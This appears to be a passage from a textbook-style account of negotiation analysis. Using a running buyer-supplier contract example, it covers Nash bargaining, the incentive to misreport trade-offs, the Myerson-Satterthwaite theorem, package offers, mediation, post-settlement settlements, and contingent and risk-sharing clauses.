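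Joint gains are hard to find partly because people negotiate one issue at a time. In Thiessen and McMahon's example, the agency and the mill have agreed on everything except whether the agency will guarantee the new scrubber. The answer has to be yes or no, so they can't split the difference, and neither wants to give in. The software proposes a package with changes on other issues, and each side scores this package exactly as highly as its own last offer. Both accept it. The software then finds another package worth almost $90,000 more to each side.

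### Choosing a point on the frontier

Most contracts are inefficient, but the efficient ones form a frontier along which one party can gain only if the other loses. Analysts have proposed several rules for choosing one point on it. Suppose first that both parties have a no-deal score of zero, so that failing to agree would be as bad for each as its worst possible contract. Three common rules then all select two-week delivery and a one-year warranty, but at very different prices.

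| Rule | Price | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product (Nash) | £126,000 | 0.575 | 0.69 |
| Equal scores | about £121,800 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Largest sum | £140,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose the price falls a fraction *t* of the way from £140,000 to £100,000. The buyer's score is 0.4 + 0.5*t* and the supplier's is 0.9 − 0.6*t*. Their product is 0.36 + 0.21*t* − 0.3*t*², which is largest when *t* is 0.35. The scores are equal when *t* is 0.4545. Their sum is 1.3 − 0.1*t*, which is largest when the price stays at £140,000.

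With the real BATNAs, both reservation values are 0.4. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over these values, 0.5*t* × (0.5 − 0.6*t*). The best *t* is now 0.417, and the price falls to about £123,300. The buyer scores 0.608 and the supplier 0.65.

A simpler way to find the Nash price is to take the midpoint between the most the buyer would pay and the least the supplier would accept. For delivery in two weeks with a one-year warranty, the buyer would pay up to £140,000 before preferring its BATNA, and the supplier would accept as little as £106,700. If the rival bidder cut its quotation from £128,000 to £120,000, the buyer's limit would fall to £132,000 and the Nash price would fall by £4,000, so the buyer would benefit from the better alternative even if it never used it.

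The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived the product rule from four conditions:

- The parties should choose an efficient contract.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally.
- Changing the zero point or unit of either party's utility scale should not change the contract.
- If they would choose a contract from a long list, they should also choose it from any shorter list that contains it, provided their no-deal outcomes are the same.

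The running example shows how these conditions lead to a single answer. The third condition allows us to measure both parties' gains over their BATNAs in pounds. At any price between £106,700 and £140,000, the two gains from the two-week, one-year package add up to about £33,300, and no other contract offers a larger total. If the parties could choose any division of £33,300 or less, their positions would be symmetrical, so by the first two conditions they should take about £16,700 each, which means a price of £123,300. The actual contracts offer fewer divisions, but they include this one, so by the fourth condition the parties should still choose it.

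The fourth condition is the most controversial. Suppose a regulator bans prices below £123,300. The Nash contract is still legal, so the Nash price doesn't change. But the buyer's score for the best contract the supplier would sign falls from 0.82 to 0.69, and a supplier might argue that the buyer should now expect less. Raiffa questions whether the condition should always apply.

He also considers a rule that takes such limits into account. It measures each party's gain as a proportion of its potential, the largest gain it could make from a contract the other would still accept. The rule picks the contract that makes the smaller of the two proportions as large as possible. Without the price ban, it gives a price of £123,300, the same as the Nash solution, and each party gets half its potential. With the ban, the buyer's potential shrinks and the rule raises the price to about £126,300.

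Sebenius (2007), in *Negotiation Analysis*, says that the field tends to play down the search for a unique solution. Analysts usually concentrate on the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal, and on how each side perceives it. That focus is sensible for the buyer, who can't calculate the Nash price without knowing that the supplier would accept £106,700. The buyer can still look for a better BATNA or learn more about the supplier's. The formulas are more useful when somebody, such as a mediator or an online platform, has both score sheets and can trust what the parties entered.

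### Comparing one party's points with the other's

Adding the two scores is arbitrary, so the contract with the largest sum does not necessarily do the most good overall. The buyer's 0.4 means 40% of the way from its worst contract in the template to its best, while the supplier's 0.9 means 90% of the way between its own extremes. Neither party was asked in its interview to compare a point for the buyer with a point for the supplier, so there is no basis for treating the two as equal in value.

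The problem is that one full point is worth different amounts of money to the two parties. It is worth £80,000 to the buyer, whose price weight of 0.5 covers a £40,000 range, and about £66,700 to the supplier. Cutting the price by £1,000 therefore raises the buyer's score by 0.0125 and lowers the supplier's by 0.015. The sum falls by 0.0025, even though the £1,000 has only moved from the supplier to the buyer. The rule chose £140,000 only because of this difference in scaling.

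If the scores are first converted to pounds, the total is £92,000 for two-week delivery and a one-year warranty at every price in the range. For the middle contract it is about £73,300. The total in pounds can therefore be used to choose the delivery time and warranty, but not the price.

The contract selected can also depend on settlements that neither party wants. Suppose someone adds warranties of up to six years to the template. Neither party's trade-offs or BATNA has changed, but the wider range changes the weights. The buyer's weights become about 0.43 for price, 0.35 for delivery and 0.22 for warranty, and the supplier's weights become 0.41, 0.07 and 0.52. The rules below apply only to contracts that beat or match both BATNAs, and they all still select a one-year warranty and two-week delivery.

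| Rule | Price with warranties of 1 to 3 years | Price with warranties of 1 to 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | £123,300 | £123,300 |
| Equal gains in score | £121,800 | £123,700 |
| Largest sum of scores | £140,000 | £106,700 |

The price selected by the largest-sum rule changes from the highest the buyer would accept to the lowest the supplier would accept, so whoever drafted the template could have decided which side the contract favored.

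The Nash price stays the same when the supplier rescales or shifts its points. If the supplier doubles all its points, the product of the gains doubles for every contract, so the same contract still has the largest product. If the supplier adds ten points to everything, its reservation value also rises by ten, so the gains don't change. Raiffa's proportion-of-potential rule has the same advantage, since doubling a party's points doubles both its gain and its potential.

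A program can find a joint gain without comparing one party's ratings with another's, because it only has to check that each party's own rating has gone up. In One Accord, each party chooses its own scale, and Thiessen and McMahon say that nobody compares the resulting ratings. Dividing the gain fairly requires a further rule, which must not depend on the units of those scales.

The parties can also agree on a common scale. Money is the natural choice when both can pay, and it removes much of the conflict between the rules. *Barter, efficiency, and money prices* (Helmedag, 2018) shows this with Nash's own example, in which two boys, Bill and Jack, swap belongings. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a ball worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 from the whole swap and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, raising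 the sum to 18 but lowering the product to 56. Bill hands over the ball because he has no better way to compensate Jack. If the numbers were dollars and the boys had cash, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack $5. Each would then gain $9, which gives both the largest sum and the largest product.

The buyer and supplier can do the same by adjusting the price. Suppose they have provisionally signed the middle contract. Moving to two weeks and one year creates a joint gain of about £18,700, and a price of £122,700 gives each half. This is also the Nash solution when the middle contract is their fallback.

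Equal gains in money aren't necessarily equal gains in welfare. A gain of £9,300 may rescue a small workshop but make no difference to a multinational. If the parties agree to count every pound equally, or to treat each side's best contract as worth 1, they are making a decision about fairness that no elicitation method can settle.

The Nash solution also depends on how preferences are measured. Adding a constant to one party's scores or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves it unchanged, but a nonlinear change to the scale can alter it. Nash's theory requires utility functions, which reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose the buyer is risk-averse, with the *k* of −0.75 used earlier, and the supplier is risk-neutral. Using the buyer's utilities instead of its additive scores leaves the efficient contracts and both reservation contracts unchanged, but the Nash price rises from £123,300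 to about £124,500 because the buyer is more afraid of losing the deal. Raiffa describes a similar difficulty in the dilemma of the rich man and the poor man. The poor man usually has more to fear from ending up with nothing, so the Nash solution tends to give him the smaller share of the money. That may well be how they would bargain, but it is an odd result for a rule that is supposed to be fair.

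## When negotiators hide or misstate their trade-offs

A mediator can calculate the Nash contract only if both parties report their weights and BATNAs truthfully, and each has a reason not to. A supplier that learns the buyer's weights can offer the fast delivery that suits them both, but it can also charge almost £4,000 a week for it.

### How much to disclose

Raiffa distinguishes three levels of disclosure. In full, open, truthful exchange, the parties tell each other the whole truth. In partial, open, truthful exchange, they tell the truth but withhold some information, usually the worst contract they would accept. When there is no open, truthful exchange, neither party can rely on what the other says.

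Under partial exchange, the buyer and the supplier could share their weights and keep their BATNAs private. The weights alone show that delivery should take two weeks and the warranty should last one year. The parties would still have to haggle over a price between £106,700 and £140,000, each knowing only its own limit.

Raiffa was surprised to find that people making deals, as opposed to settling disputes, often come close to a full exchange of information. This is an experienced negotiator's impression, not a measured frequency, but it is plausible for parties who expect to deal with each other again.

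### What a lie about weights can gain

Suppose a mediator has seen both parties' outside offers in writing, so neither can lie about its BATNA. The mediator asks each party for its weights, uses them to score the outside offers, and recommends the Nash contract. If both parties report their weights honestly, that contract specifies delivery in two weeks with a one-year warranty at £123,300.

The buyer instead reports weights of 0.625 for price, 0.25 for delivery and 0.125 for warranty. It still appears to value a year of warranty at £4,000, but a week's faster delivery at only £2,000. The buyer's outside offer is £128,000 for delivery in five weeks, so the mediator concludes that the buyer would pay at most £134,000 for delivery in two, when its true limit is £140,000. The Nash price lies midway between the buyer's apparent limit and the supplier's £106,700, so the lie lowers it by £3,000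 to £120,300, to the buyer's gain and the supplier's loss.

The supplier can misstate its weights in the same way. If it reports weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a week appears to cost it £2,500. The table gives the mediator's recommendation for several combinations of reports and each party's resulting true score.

| Buyer's reported value of a week | Supplier's reported cost of a week | Delivery | Price | Buyer's true score | Supplier's true score |
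|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 (true) | £833 (true) | 2 weeks | £123,300 | 0.608 | 0.650 |
| £2,000 | £833 (true) | 2 weeks | £120,300 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| £500 | £833 (true) | 10 weeks | £112,750 | 0.341 | 0.591 |
| £4,000 (true) | £2,500 | 2 weeks | £130,000 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| £2,000 | £2,500 | 10 weeks | £109,000 | 0.388 | 0.535 |

If the buyer claims that a week is worth only £500, the mediator concludes that faster delivery costs the supplier more than it is worth to the buyer, and leaves delivery at ten weeks. Both parties do worse than if the buyer had been honest, and the buyer does worse than its BATNA, which scores 0.4. The buyer could safely have claimed as little as £833, but it doesn't know that figure.

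Two moderate lies can do the same damage. In the last row, each lie would have benefited the party who told it if the other party had been honest. Together, the lies hide the gain from fast delivery, and the buyer should refuse the resulting contract.

So each party does better to lie if it expects the other to be honest, and to be honest if it expects the other to lie. Raiffa finds the same pattern in a game where a buyer and a seller submit sealed prices. The more the other players lie, the better it is to be honest, and vice versa. But people don't always respond to such incentives. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that players persistently shaded their bids and chose dominated strategies, meaning that another strategy would have done at least as well whatever the other side did.

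### What Myerson and Satterthwaite proved

Better rules might seem able to remove the temptation to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in the simplest kind of bargain they can't do so without giving something up. One person owns a single object and another may buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. The theorem makes these further assumptions:

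- The two values are statistically independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile.
- Both people are risk-neutral.
- Either can refuse to take part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that a sale happens if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

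The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. For any procedure and any pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, a coordinator could ask both people for their values and then play their strategies for them. Anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, so their strategy would not have been a best reply. The proof therefore needs to examine only procedures in which each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.

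However, honest reporting requires a subsidy. Suppose the buyer and the supplier have settled on two weeks and one year, and only the price is open. The mediator could make honesty safe by charging the buyer the supplier's reported minimum and paying the supplier the buyer's reported maximum. Each party's report would then affect whether the deal goes ahead, but not the price that party pays or receives. The buyer would pay £106,700 and the supplier would receive £140,000, so someone else would have to supply the £33,300 difference, which is the whole gain from the deal. When both limits can fall anywhere in the same range, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula implies that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy than this one.

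They also work out the best that the parties can do without a subsidy when every value in the range is equally likely. If both limits could fall anywhere between £100,000 and £140,000, the best procedure would complete a deal only when the buyer's limit was at least £10,000 above the supplier's. One such procedure is simple. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had already worked out how rational players would bid:

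- With true limits of £140,000 and £106,700, the buyer offers £130,000, the supplier asks for £114,400, and they trade at £122,200.
- With true limits of £120,000 and £115,000, the buyer offers £116,700, the supplier asks for £120,000, and a deal worth £5,000 falls through.

This procedure loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but the lost deals are the small ones and together account for only about 16% of the possible gain.

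The result depends on its assumptions. If the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade also becomes possible when people are sufficiently risk-averse, or when their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

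Private information can do more harm when it concerns the quality of the goods. Raiffa describes an exercise by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a bidder. Only the owners know the value. If the bidder offers $60, they accept only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them. Those shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the bidder, who therefore loses an average of $15 a share when the offer is accepted. Any other positive offer also loses money on average, even though the company is always worth more to the bidder. Of 123 business students who named a price, about three-quarters offered $50 or more, as did nearly two-thirds of another 66 who played for money.

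### Private information about several issues

The theorem concerns one object, so it applies directly to a contract only if the parties bargain over each issue separately. They may do better by negotiating over packages of issues. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) illustrates this with an example. Alice has four rugs, each worth either 0 or 8 to her and either 2 or 10 to Bob. Each of the four possible combinations of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows the other's value for any particular rug. Both know that trading the right three rugs would create a total gain of 14.

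If Alice sells the rugs one at a time, she can be sure of selling both of the rugs she values at 0 only if she asks no more than 2 for each. She will be tempted to ask for more to find out which one Bob really wants, so some trades will happen late or not at all. She can instead offer both of these rugs, plus his choice of one of the other two, for 15, without having to find out which rugs he likes. Bob picks the one he values at 10. The three rugs are worth 22 to him and 8 to her, so each gains 7.

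This works because both parties know the size of the total gain. Each can ask for a share of it and let the other choose the package, and misstating their preferences only makes the total smaller. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) prove that efficient trade is possible in such settings if the parties can make varied enough offers, but that every equilibrium is inefficient if they negotiate each good separately.

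Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) tested these predictions in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, a laboratory study with 930 participants. Each pair bargained over three items, and the computer drew the buyer's values and the seller's costs at random from 0 to 33. Items with a gain of 8 or less were the hardest to trade.

| What each pair knew | Offers allowed | Small-gain items traded |
|---|---|---|
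| Own values or costs only | Both kinds, pooled | 57% |
| Also the total gain | One item at a time | 54% |
| Also the total gain | Any package | 72% |
| Everything | Both kinds, pooled | 81% |

When the pair knew the total gain, packages raised the rate by 18 percentage points, but only if more than one item was worth trading. Packages made no significant difference when the pair didn't know the total. But when a lot was at stake, well-informed pairs were more likely to hold out for a bigger share and end up with nothing.

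Two firms seldom know their total gain exactly. Jackson and colleagues point out that it becomes more predictable when a contract has many independent issues, because surprises on different issues tend to cancel out. With only a few issues, whether efficient trade is possible depends on the details. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two different assets with private values. If one party owns both assets at the start, efficient trade is possible when they are substitutes but not when they are complements. If each party owns one, the reverse is true. Efficient trade can therefore still be impossible with several issues, as in the 1983 result.

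### Mistaking the other side's interests

Negotiators also miss joint gains when neither side is hiding its trade-offs. The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie studied the fixed-pie belief, the assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own. A buyer who assumes that delivery time matters as much to the supplier as to itself will not think of offering a higher price for faster delivery.

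The belief can even lead parties to a worse outcome on issues where they want the same thing. Suppose the contract must also name a depot, and both parties prefer Bristol to Leeds. If each assumes that the other wants Leeds, they may settle on Leeds as a compromise. Psychologists call this a lose-lose agreement. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* and found such agreements to be pervasive.

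Lose-lose agreements, in which both parties prefer Bristol but settle on Leeds, may result from misjudging what the other side wants as well as from concealment. Even when both want Bristol, a supplier might pretend to prefer Leeds so that it can charge for "conceding" Bristol. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to ask negotiators privately what they think the other side wants, as well as recording what they sign.

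The belief may also depend on how many people are negotiating. In three studies, *The "Fixed" Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* found that it was weaker in larger groups than in pairs. The groups used more cooperative strategies, but their contracts were only as efficient as the pairs' contracts. The weaker belief may still have helped, since a larger group has a harder problem to solve.

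Bluffing, misjudging the other side and searching badly could each explain why the contracts Raiffa's students reached varied so widely, but the final contracts alone don't show how much each contributed. Uncertainty about their own preferences can't explain the variation, because the students knew their own scores exactly.

### Offering several packages at once

One remedy is for a negotiator to make several offers that their own side scores equally and let the other side choose. The buyer could make these three offers to the supplier.

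| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120,000 | 2 weeks | 1 year | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| £128,000 | 2 weeks | 3 years | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| £104,000 | 6 weeks | 1 year | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The supplier prefers the first, which is also the only efficient one. The buyer has found it without asking about the supplier's weights or giving up any points.

The Program on Negotiation's *post settlement settlement* page recommends several equivalent offers for dealing with reluctant counterparts, because they let a negotiator make proposals without signalling commitment to any of them. But a supplier that guesses the offers are equivalent can work out that the buyer would accept four weeks' delay for £16,000, and so values a week at £4,000. The buyer's BATNA stays hidden, which makes this a form of partial exchange. Lying is risky, because if the buyer prices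 slow delivery as if it hardly mattered, the supplier may accept that offer.

*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) used a meta-analysis and two further studies to examine offers covering several issues as a way for negotiators who don't trust each other to reach joint gains. Laboratory results from Bochet and colleagues suggest caution, because packages helped their pairs only when both sides knew how much there was to gain.

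### A single negotiating text

When neither side trusts the other's proposals, a mediator can write a complete draft and ask both to criticise it, with neither having to accept anything yet. The mediator revises the draft in response and repeats the process until further changes no longer help. President Carter used this method at Camp David in 1978, in talks between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel.

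For the buyer and the supplier, the drafts might run like this.

| Draft | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120,000 | 6 weeks | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | £125,000 | 4 weeks | 2 years | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 3 | £118,000 | 4 weeks | 1 year | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 4 | £123,000 | 2 weeks | 1 year | 0.61 | 0.65 |

A mediator can revise a draft contract repeatedly, asking the parties only whether each version is better than the last. The parties can reach the efficient frontier this way without reporting any weights, although the mediator has to guess which changes to try. A computer can do the redrafting when a contract has many clauses.

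The method doesn't stop a party from rejecting a good draft in the hope of a better one. The mediator also strongly influences who gains most, because both parties would have preferred the second draft to the first at many other prices too. Camp David is weak evidence that the text itself works. Raiffa describes Carter as a mediator with clout who could offer both countries inducements of his own, and few mediators of supply contracts can do that.

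### The neutral joint analyst

Raiffa's neutral joint analyst combines mediation with decision analysis. The analyst helps the parties write a template, works privately with each on its trade-offs and BATNA, and then looks for an efficient and fair contract. In Raiffa's sample letter, the analyst asks each client for "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth" and lets the client decide what the other side may hear. The parties can agree beforehand to accept the analyst's solution, and they can try the analyst on an easy problem first.

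The letter assumes that clients will be honest, because paying an analyst and then supplying false information would be pointless. But false information can be useful, as it was to the buyer that gained £3,000 by lying. Raiffa does allow for dishonesty about reservation values, and suggests sealed bids as a remedy. However, parties who use sealed bids sometimes miss worthwhile deals, as the price-naming game shows.

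*Integrative Analytical Assessment* (Chen and Underwood, 1988) describes a real case from 1985, when the Detroit Edison Company wanted to contract out some of its meter reading and discussed the work with its subsidiary, Syndeco. Detroit Edison wanted to pay $0.28 per reading. Syndeco wanted $0.495 in the first year, falling to $0.30 by the fifth. The talks broke down, Syndeco didn't bid, and two other firms got the work.

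The analyst interviewed eleven people at Detroit Edison and four at Syndeco, then asked representatives of both sides to score the possible outcomes. Detroit Edison put 40 of its 100 points on the cost per reading. Syndeco gave cost much less weight. It put the most points, 17 each, on how routes were assigned and on its freedom to use new technology. Both sides could therefore gain if Syndeco charged less in return for more freedom to run the operation its own way. The analyst presented this as an example and left the parties to negotiate. They signed a contract the following year, and both considered the analysis instrumental in reaching it.

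The case shows that managers will supply such numbers, and that the numbers can help find a trade that an argument about price has obscured. It can't show that the parties would have failed without them, because the analyst also recommended clarifying Syndeco's role within the company and giving managers incentives to cooperate, and those changes might have been enough. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary also have less reason to deceive each other than most firms do. Chen and Underwood, who developed the method, call the result only a modest success.

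They think such analysis is rare because few negotiators quantify their trade-offs, and those who do fear the other side will exploit the figures. Spector (1993), in *Supporting Negotiations*, adds that diplomats tend to see negotiation as an art, have no quantitative training and know little of the research. Delegations often arrive at complicated talks having barely assessed their own interests, let alone anyone else's. He also blames the analysts for promoting their techniques instead of finding out what negotiators need to know and when. Advising only one side, as the analysts did in the Panama Canal talks, avoids the problem of disclosure, but then nobody has reliable figures for both parties.

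### Improving a contract after signing it

In *Post-settlement settlements*, Raiffa suggested that after the parties reach a deal, an analyst look for another contract that both would prefer. Either party can insist on keeping the original. Because the signed contract replaces each party's BATNA as the minimum it will accept, neither has to reveal what it would have done without a deal.

This protects the parties' BATNAs but not their weights. Suppose the buyer and the supplier have signed a contract in the middle of every range. If the buyer claims that a week is worth only £2,000, the Nash price for two weeks and one year falls from £122,700 to £118,700. If the supplier also claimed that a week cost it £2,500, the analyst would propose ten-week delivery at £104,000 and the buyer would refuse. The parties would then lose the improvement but keep the original contract.

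*Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) shows that an inefficient contract may be needed to keep negotiators honest. Suppose a supplier can't tell whether a buyer is hurried and values each week of earlier delivery at £4,000, or is relaxed and values it at £1,000. Delivering a week earlier costs the supplier £833, so even the relaxed buyer should have delivery in two weeks. But if buyers who say they are relaxed get the same delivery at a lower price, hurried buyers will say they are relaxed too. The supplier can prevent this by attaching slower delivery to the cheaper contract, although this wastes £167 for each week of delay when the buyer really is relaxed.

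A post-settlement settlement would remove that waste, but hurried buyers who expected one would claim to be relaxed, sign the cheap contract, and then negotiate for speed. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the best arrangement requires a binding commitment not to renegotiate. This objection to renegotiation matters most to a firm that offers many buyers a menu of contracts designed to keep them honest. Two firms that have split the difference on every issue have no such incentives to protect, although either might bargain harder over the first contract if it knew that this would set the least it could get from the second.

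Few people seem to have tried post-settlement settlements. In *Truth 23. Postsettlement settlements*, a negotiation teacher who admires the idea reports never having met a business person who knew about it. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes a version that needs no analyst or scores, in which the parties ask each other whether they could improve the agreement for both. He says that they often uncover mistaken assumptions when they do. The buyer could ask what it would cost to deliver two weeks sooner, and if the price was too high, they would still have their original contract.

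## Contract terms for uncertain events and scoring rules for bids

Two firms that have agreed on price, delivery time and warranty may still disagree about what will happen after they sign. Suppose the contract promises delivery in six weeks. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance the goods will come four weeks late, and the supplier thinks the chance is 10%. Instead of arguing about it, they can add a contingent clause, a term whose effect depends on an event that hasn't happened yet.

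### Betting on a disagreement

Suppose the supplier agrees to pay £20,000 if the goods are late, and the buyer agrees to a price £5,000 higher. The buyer expects to receive 0.4 × £20,000, or £8,000, and the supplier expects to pay out 0.1 × £20,000, or £2,000. Each therefore gains £3,000 by its own estimate. Both would expect to gain from any price increase between £2,000 and £8,000.

These gains are less reliable than the gain from faster delivery, because the clause only moves money from one firm to the other. If the true chance of lateness is 25%, the penalty is worth £5,000 and neither firm gains on average. Eliaz and Spiegler's *Speculative Contracts* treats such clauses as bets between people whose beliefs differ, perhaps because one of them is too optimistic.

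Most of this penalty is insurance, however. A four-week delay costs the buyer £16,000, so a £16,000 penalty would leave it equally well off whether or not the goods were late, and it would not need to agree with the supplier about the odds. Without a penalty, the buyer would want £6,400 off the price to cover the expected delay, the supplier would consider £1,600 enough, and the deal might collapse. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* adds that such clauses can prevent lawsuits because they specify the consequences of each event in advance.

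### Hidden information, effort and measurement

The supplier may be confident because it knows something the buyer doesn't. Suppose the buyer's 40% is an average over two equally likely kinds of supplier, reliable ones with a 10% chance of being late and overstretched ones with a 70% chance. An overstretched supplier would expect to pay £14,000 under the clause, so it would refuse. Only a reliable supplier would accept, and the clause would then be worth only £2,000 to the buyer. The buyer would have overpaid by £3,000, for the same reason that bidders lose money on the company shares in Raiffa's exercise. The buyer should instead offer about £2,500 for the clause. A reliable supplier would still accept, and a refusal would suggest that the supplier is overstretched.

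The clause also changes how the parties behave. A supplier facing a £20,000 penalty would pay £1,500 for an extra shift that cut the chance of lateness from 10% to 2%, because its expected penalty would fall by £1,600. That helps the buyer, but the penalty also leaves the buyer £4,000 better off if the goods are late than if they are on time, so it may be slow to approve the drawings. Reducing the penalty to £16,000 removes that incentive. English courts may not enforce a much larger penalty if it is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in punctual delivery. A research project summarised on Grantome studied bets whose outcome the parties can manipulate, and found that efficient bets generally become harder to arrange as the costs of manipulation become more uneven.

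The parties also have to agree on what "late" means. The goods might count as delivered when they leave the factory, reach the depot or pass inspection. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that if only one party can observe the event, it may lie about it. They also note that a contract covering many events becomes unwieldy. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, and the parties may fail to foresee the one that matters.

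### Sharing risk in proportion to risk tolerance

Parties who agree about the odds can still gain if one of them can bear risk more easily. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, measures this ability by risk tolerance, which is roughly the sum *r* at which someone would be indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning *r* or losing half of *r*. With an exponential utility function, *u*(*x*) = −e^(−*x*/*R*), the risk tolerance *R* is the same at every level of wealth.

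The buyer with a *k* of −0.75 has such a function, because utility independence made its utility exponential in value. Its risk tolerance is about £58,000, which we round to £60,000, and we assume the supplier's is £20,000.

Let *X* be an uncertain sum that the two must share, with *y* going to the buyer and *X* − *y* to the supplier.

1. An efficient sharing rule maximises a weighted total of their expected utilities, λE[*u*₁(*y*)] + (1 − λ)E[*u*₂(*X* − *y*)]. If they agree on the probabilities, this means maximising the weighted total separately for each possible *X*.
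2. At the maximum, moving a pound from one to the other makes no difference to the total, so λ*u*₁′(*y*) = (1 − λ)*u*₂′(*X* − *y*).
3. With exponential utilities, this becomes (λ/*R*₁)e^(−*y*/*R*₁) = ((1 − λ)/*R*₂)e^(−(*X* − *y*)/*R*₂).
4. Taking logarithms gives *y*/*R*₁ = (*X* − *y*)/*R*₂ + a constant.
5. Solving for *y* gives *y* = [*R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)]*X* + *c*, where *c* is a fixed payment.

The buyer should therefore bear 60/(60 + 20), or three-quarters, of any shared risk. The weight λ affects only the fixed payment, so the parties can negotiate *c* without changing the efficient split. Robert Wilson developed the general theory in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), and *Optimal Risk Exchanges* describes the same proportional rule for insurers that pool their losses.

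Suppose the supplier's costs depend on the uncertain price of steel and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £10,000. For exponential utility and a normally distributed risk, *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), a set of teaching exercises, gives the certainty equivalent as the mean minus the cost of bearing the risk, which is the variance divided by 2*R*.

| Buyer's share of the risk | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the supplier | Total |
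|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed price) | £0 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Half | £208 | £625 | £833 |
| Three-quarters | £469 | £156 | £625 |
| All | £833 | £0 | £833 |

Moving from a fixed price to the three-quarters rule saves £1,875 in total. In return, the buyer would want the expected price cut by at least £469, and the supplier would accept a cut of up to £2,344. The clause should follow a published steel index, because a supplier that could pass on three-quarters of its own steel bill would have little reason to look for cheaper steel.

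When the parties also disagree about probabilities, the efficient rule adds a bet. The derivation is the same, except that each party's marginal utility is multiplied by its own probability for the outcome, *p*₁ or *p*₂. This adds the term [*R*₁*R*₂/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)] ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) to the buyer's share. For the late delivery, the bet is £15,000 × ln 6, or about £26,900. The supplier should also bear a quarter of the buyer's £16,000 loss, which brings the penalty to £30,900. That is almost twice the harm, because the formula leaves out the buyer's temptation to cause the delay.

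Raiffa shows how these motives mix in the case of George, an oil prospector who invites Lloyd, an investor, to share a well. The result could range from a $70,000 loss to a $200,000 gain. George is short of cash and wants Lloyd to absorb most of any loss. Lloyd wants George to bear some of it so that George has a reason to be careful. George also gives the $200,000 gain a 10% chance, while Lloyd gives it only 5%, which is a reason for George to take more of that gain in exchange for less of something else.

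Wilson's theory also covers when a group that shares risks can act as a single decision maker. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects his main result on this point, showing that when members' beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient but not always necessary for the group to act this way. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) derives sharing rules for people who also care whether the division is equitable.

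Smith reports that managers in the same firm often differ in their risk tolerance, so one may reject an investment that others would accept. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst who interviewed top executives, typically found a company's risk tolerance to be about a sixth of its equity. For a firm with £60 million of equity, that is £10 million, and bearing the whole steel risk would cost it about £5. Smith argues that large companies with diversified shareholders should be even more tolerant. A small supplier selling to such a company should pass on nearly all the risk that it can't influence.

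### Differences in the value of time

Raiffa lists time among the differences that create joint gains. Suppose the buyer owes £120,000 a year from now. The buyer can borrow at 5% and the supplier only at 15%, so the debt costs the buyer £114,300 in today's money and is worth £104,300 to the supplier. If the buyer pays £109,300 now instead, each gains about £5,000. Paying early is in effect a loan to the supplier, so the buyer should first ask why the supplier has to pay 15%. If it is because the supplier might go bankrupt, the buyer could lose both the money and the goods.

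### Paying to withdraw

Sandholm and Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts for software agents. Instead of listing events, such a contract lets either agent withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in the contract, so nobody has to verify why it left. A penalty of zero creates no commitment, and a high enough penalty makes the contract binding.

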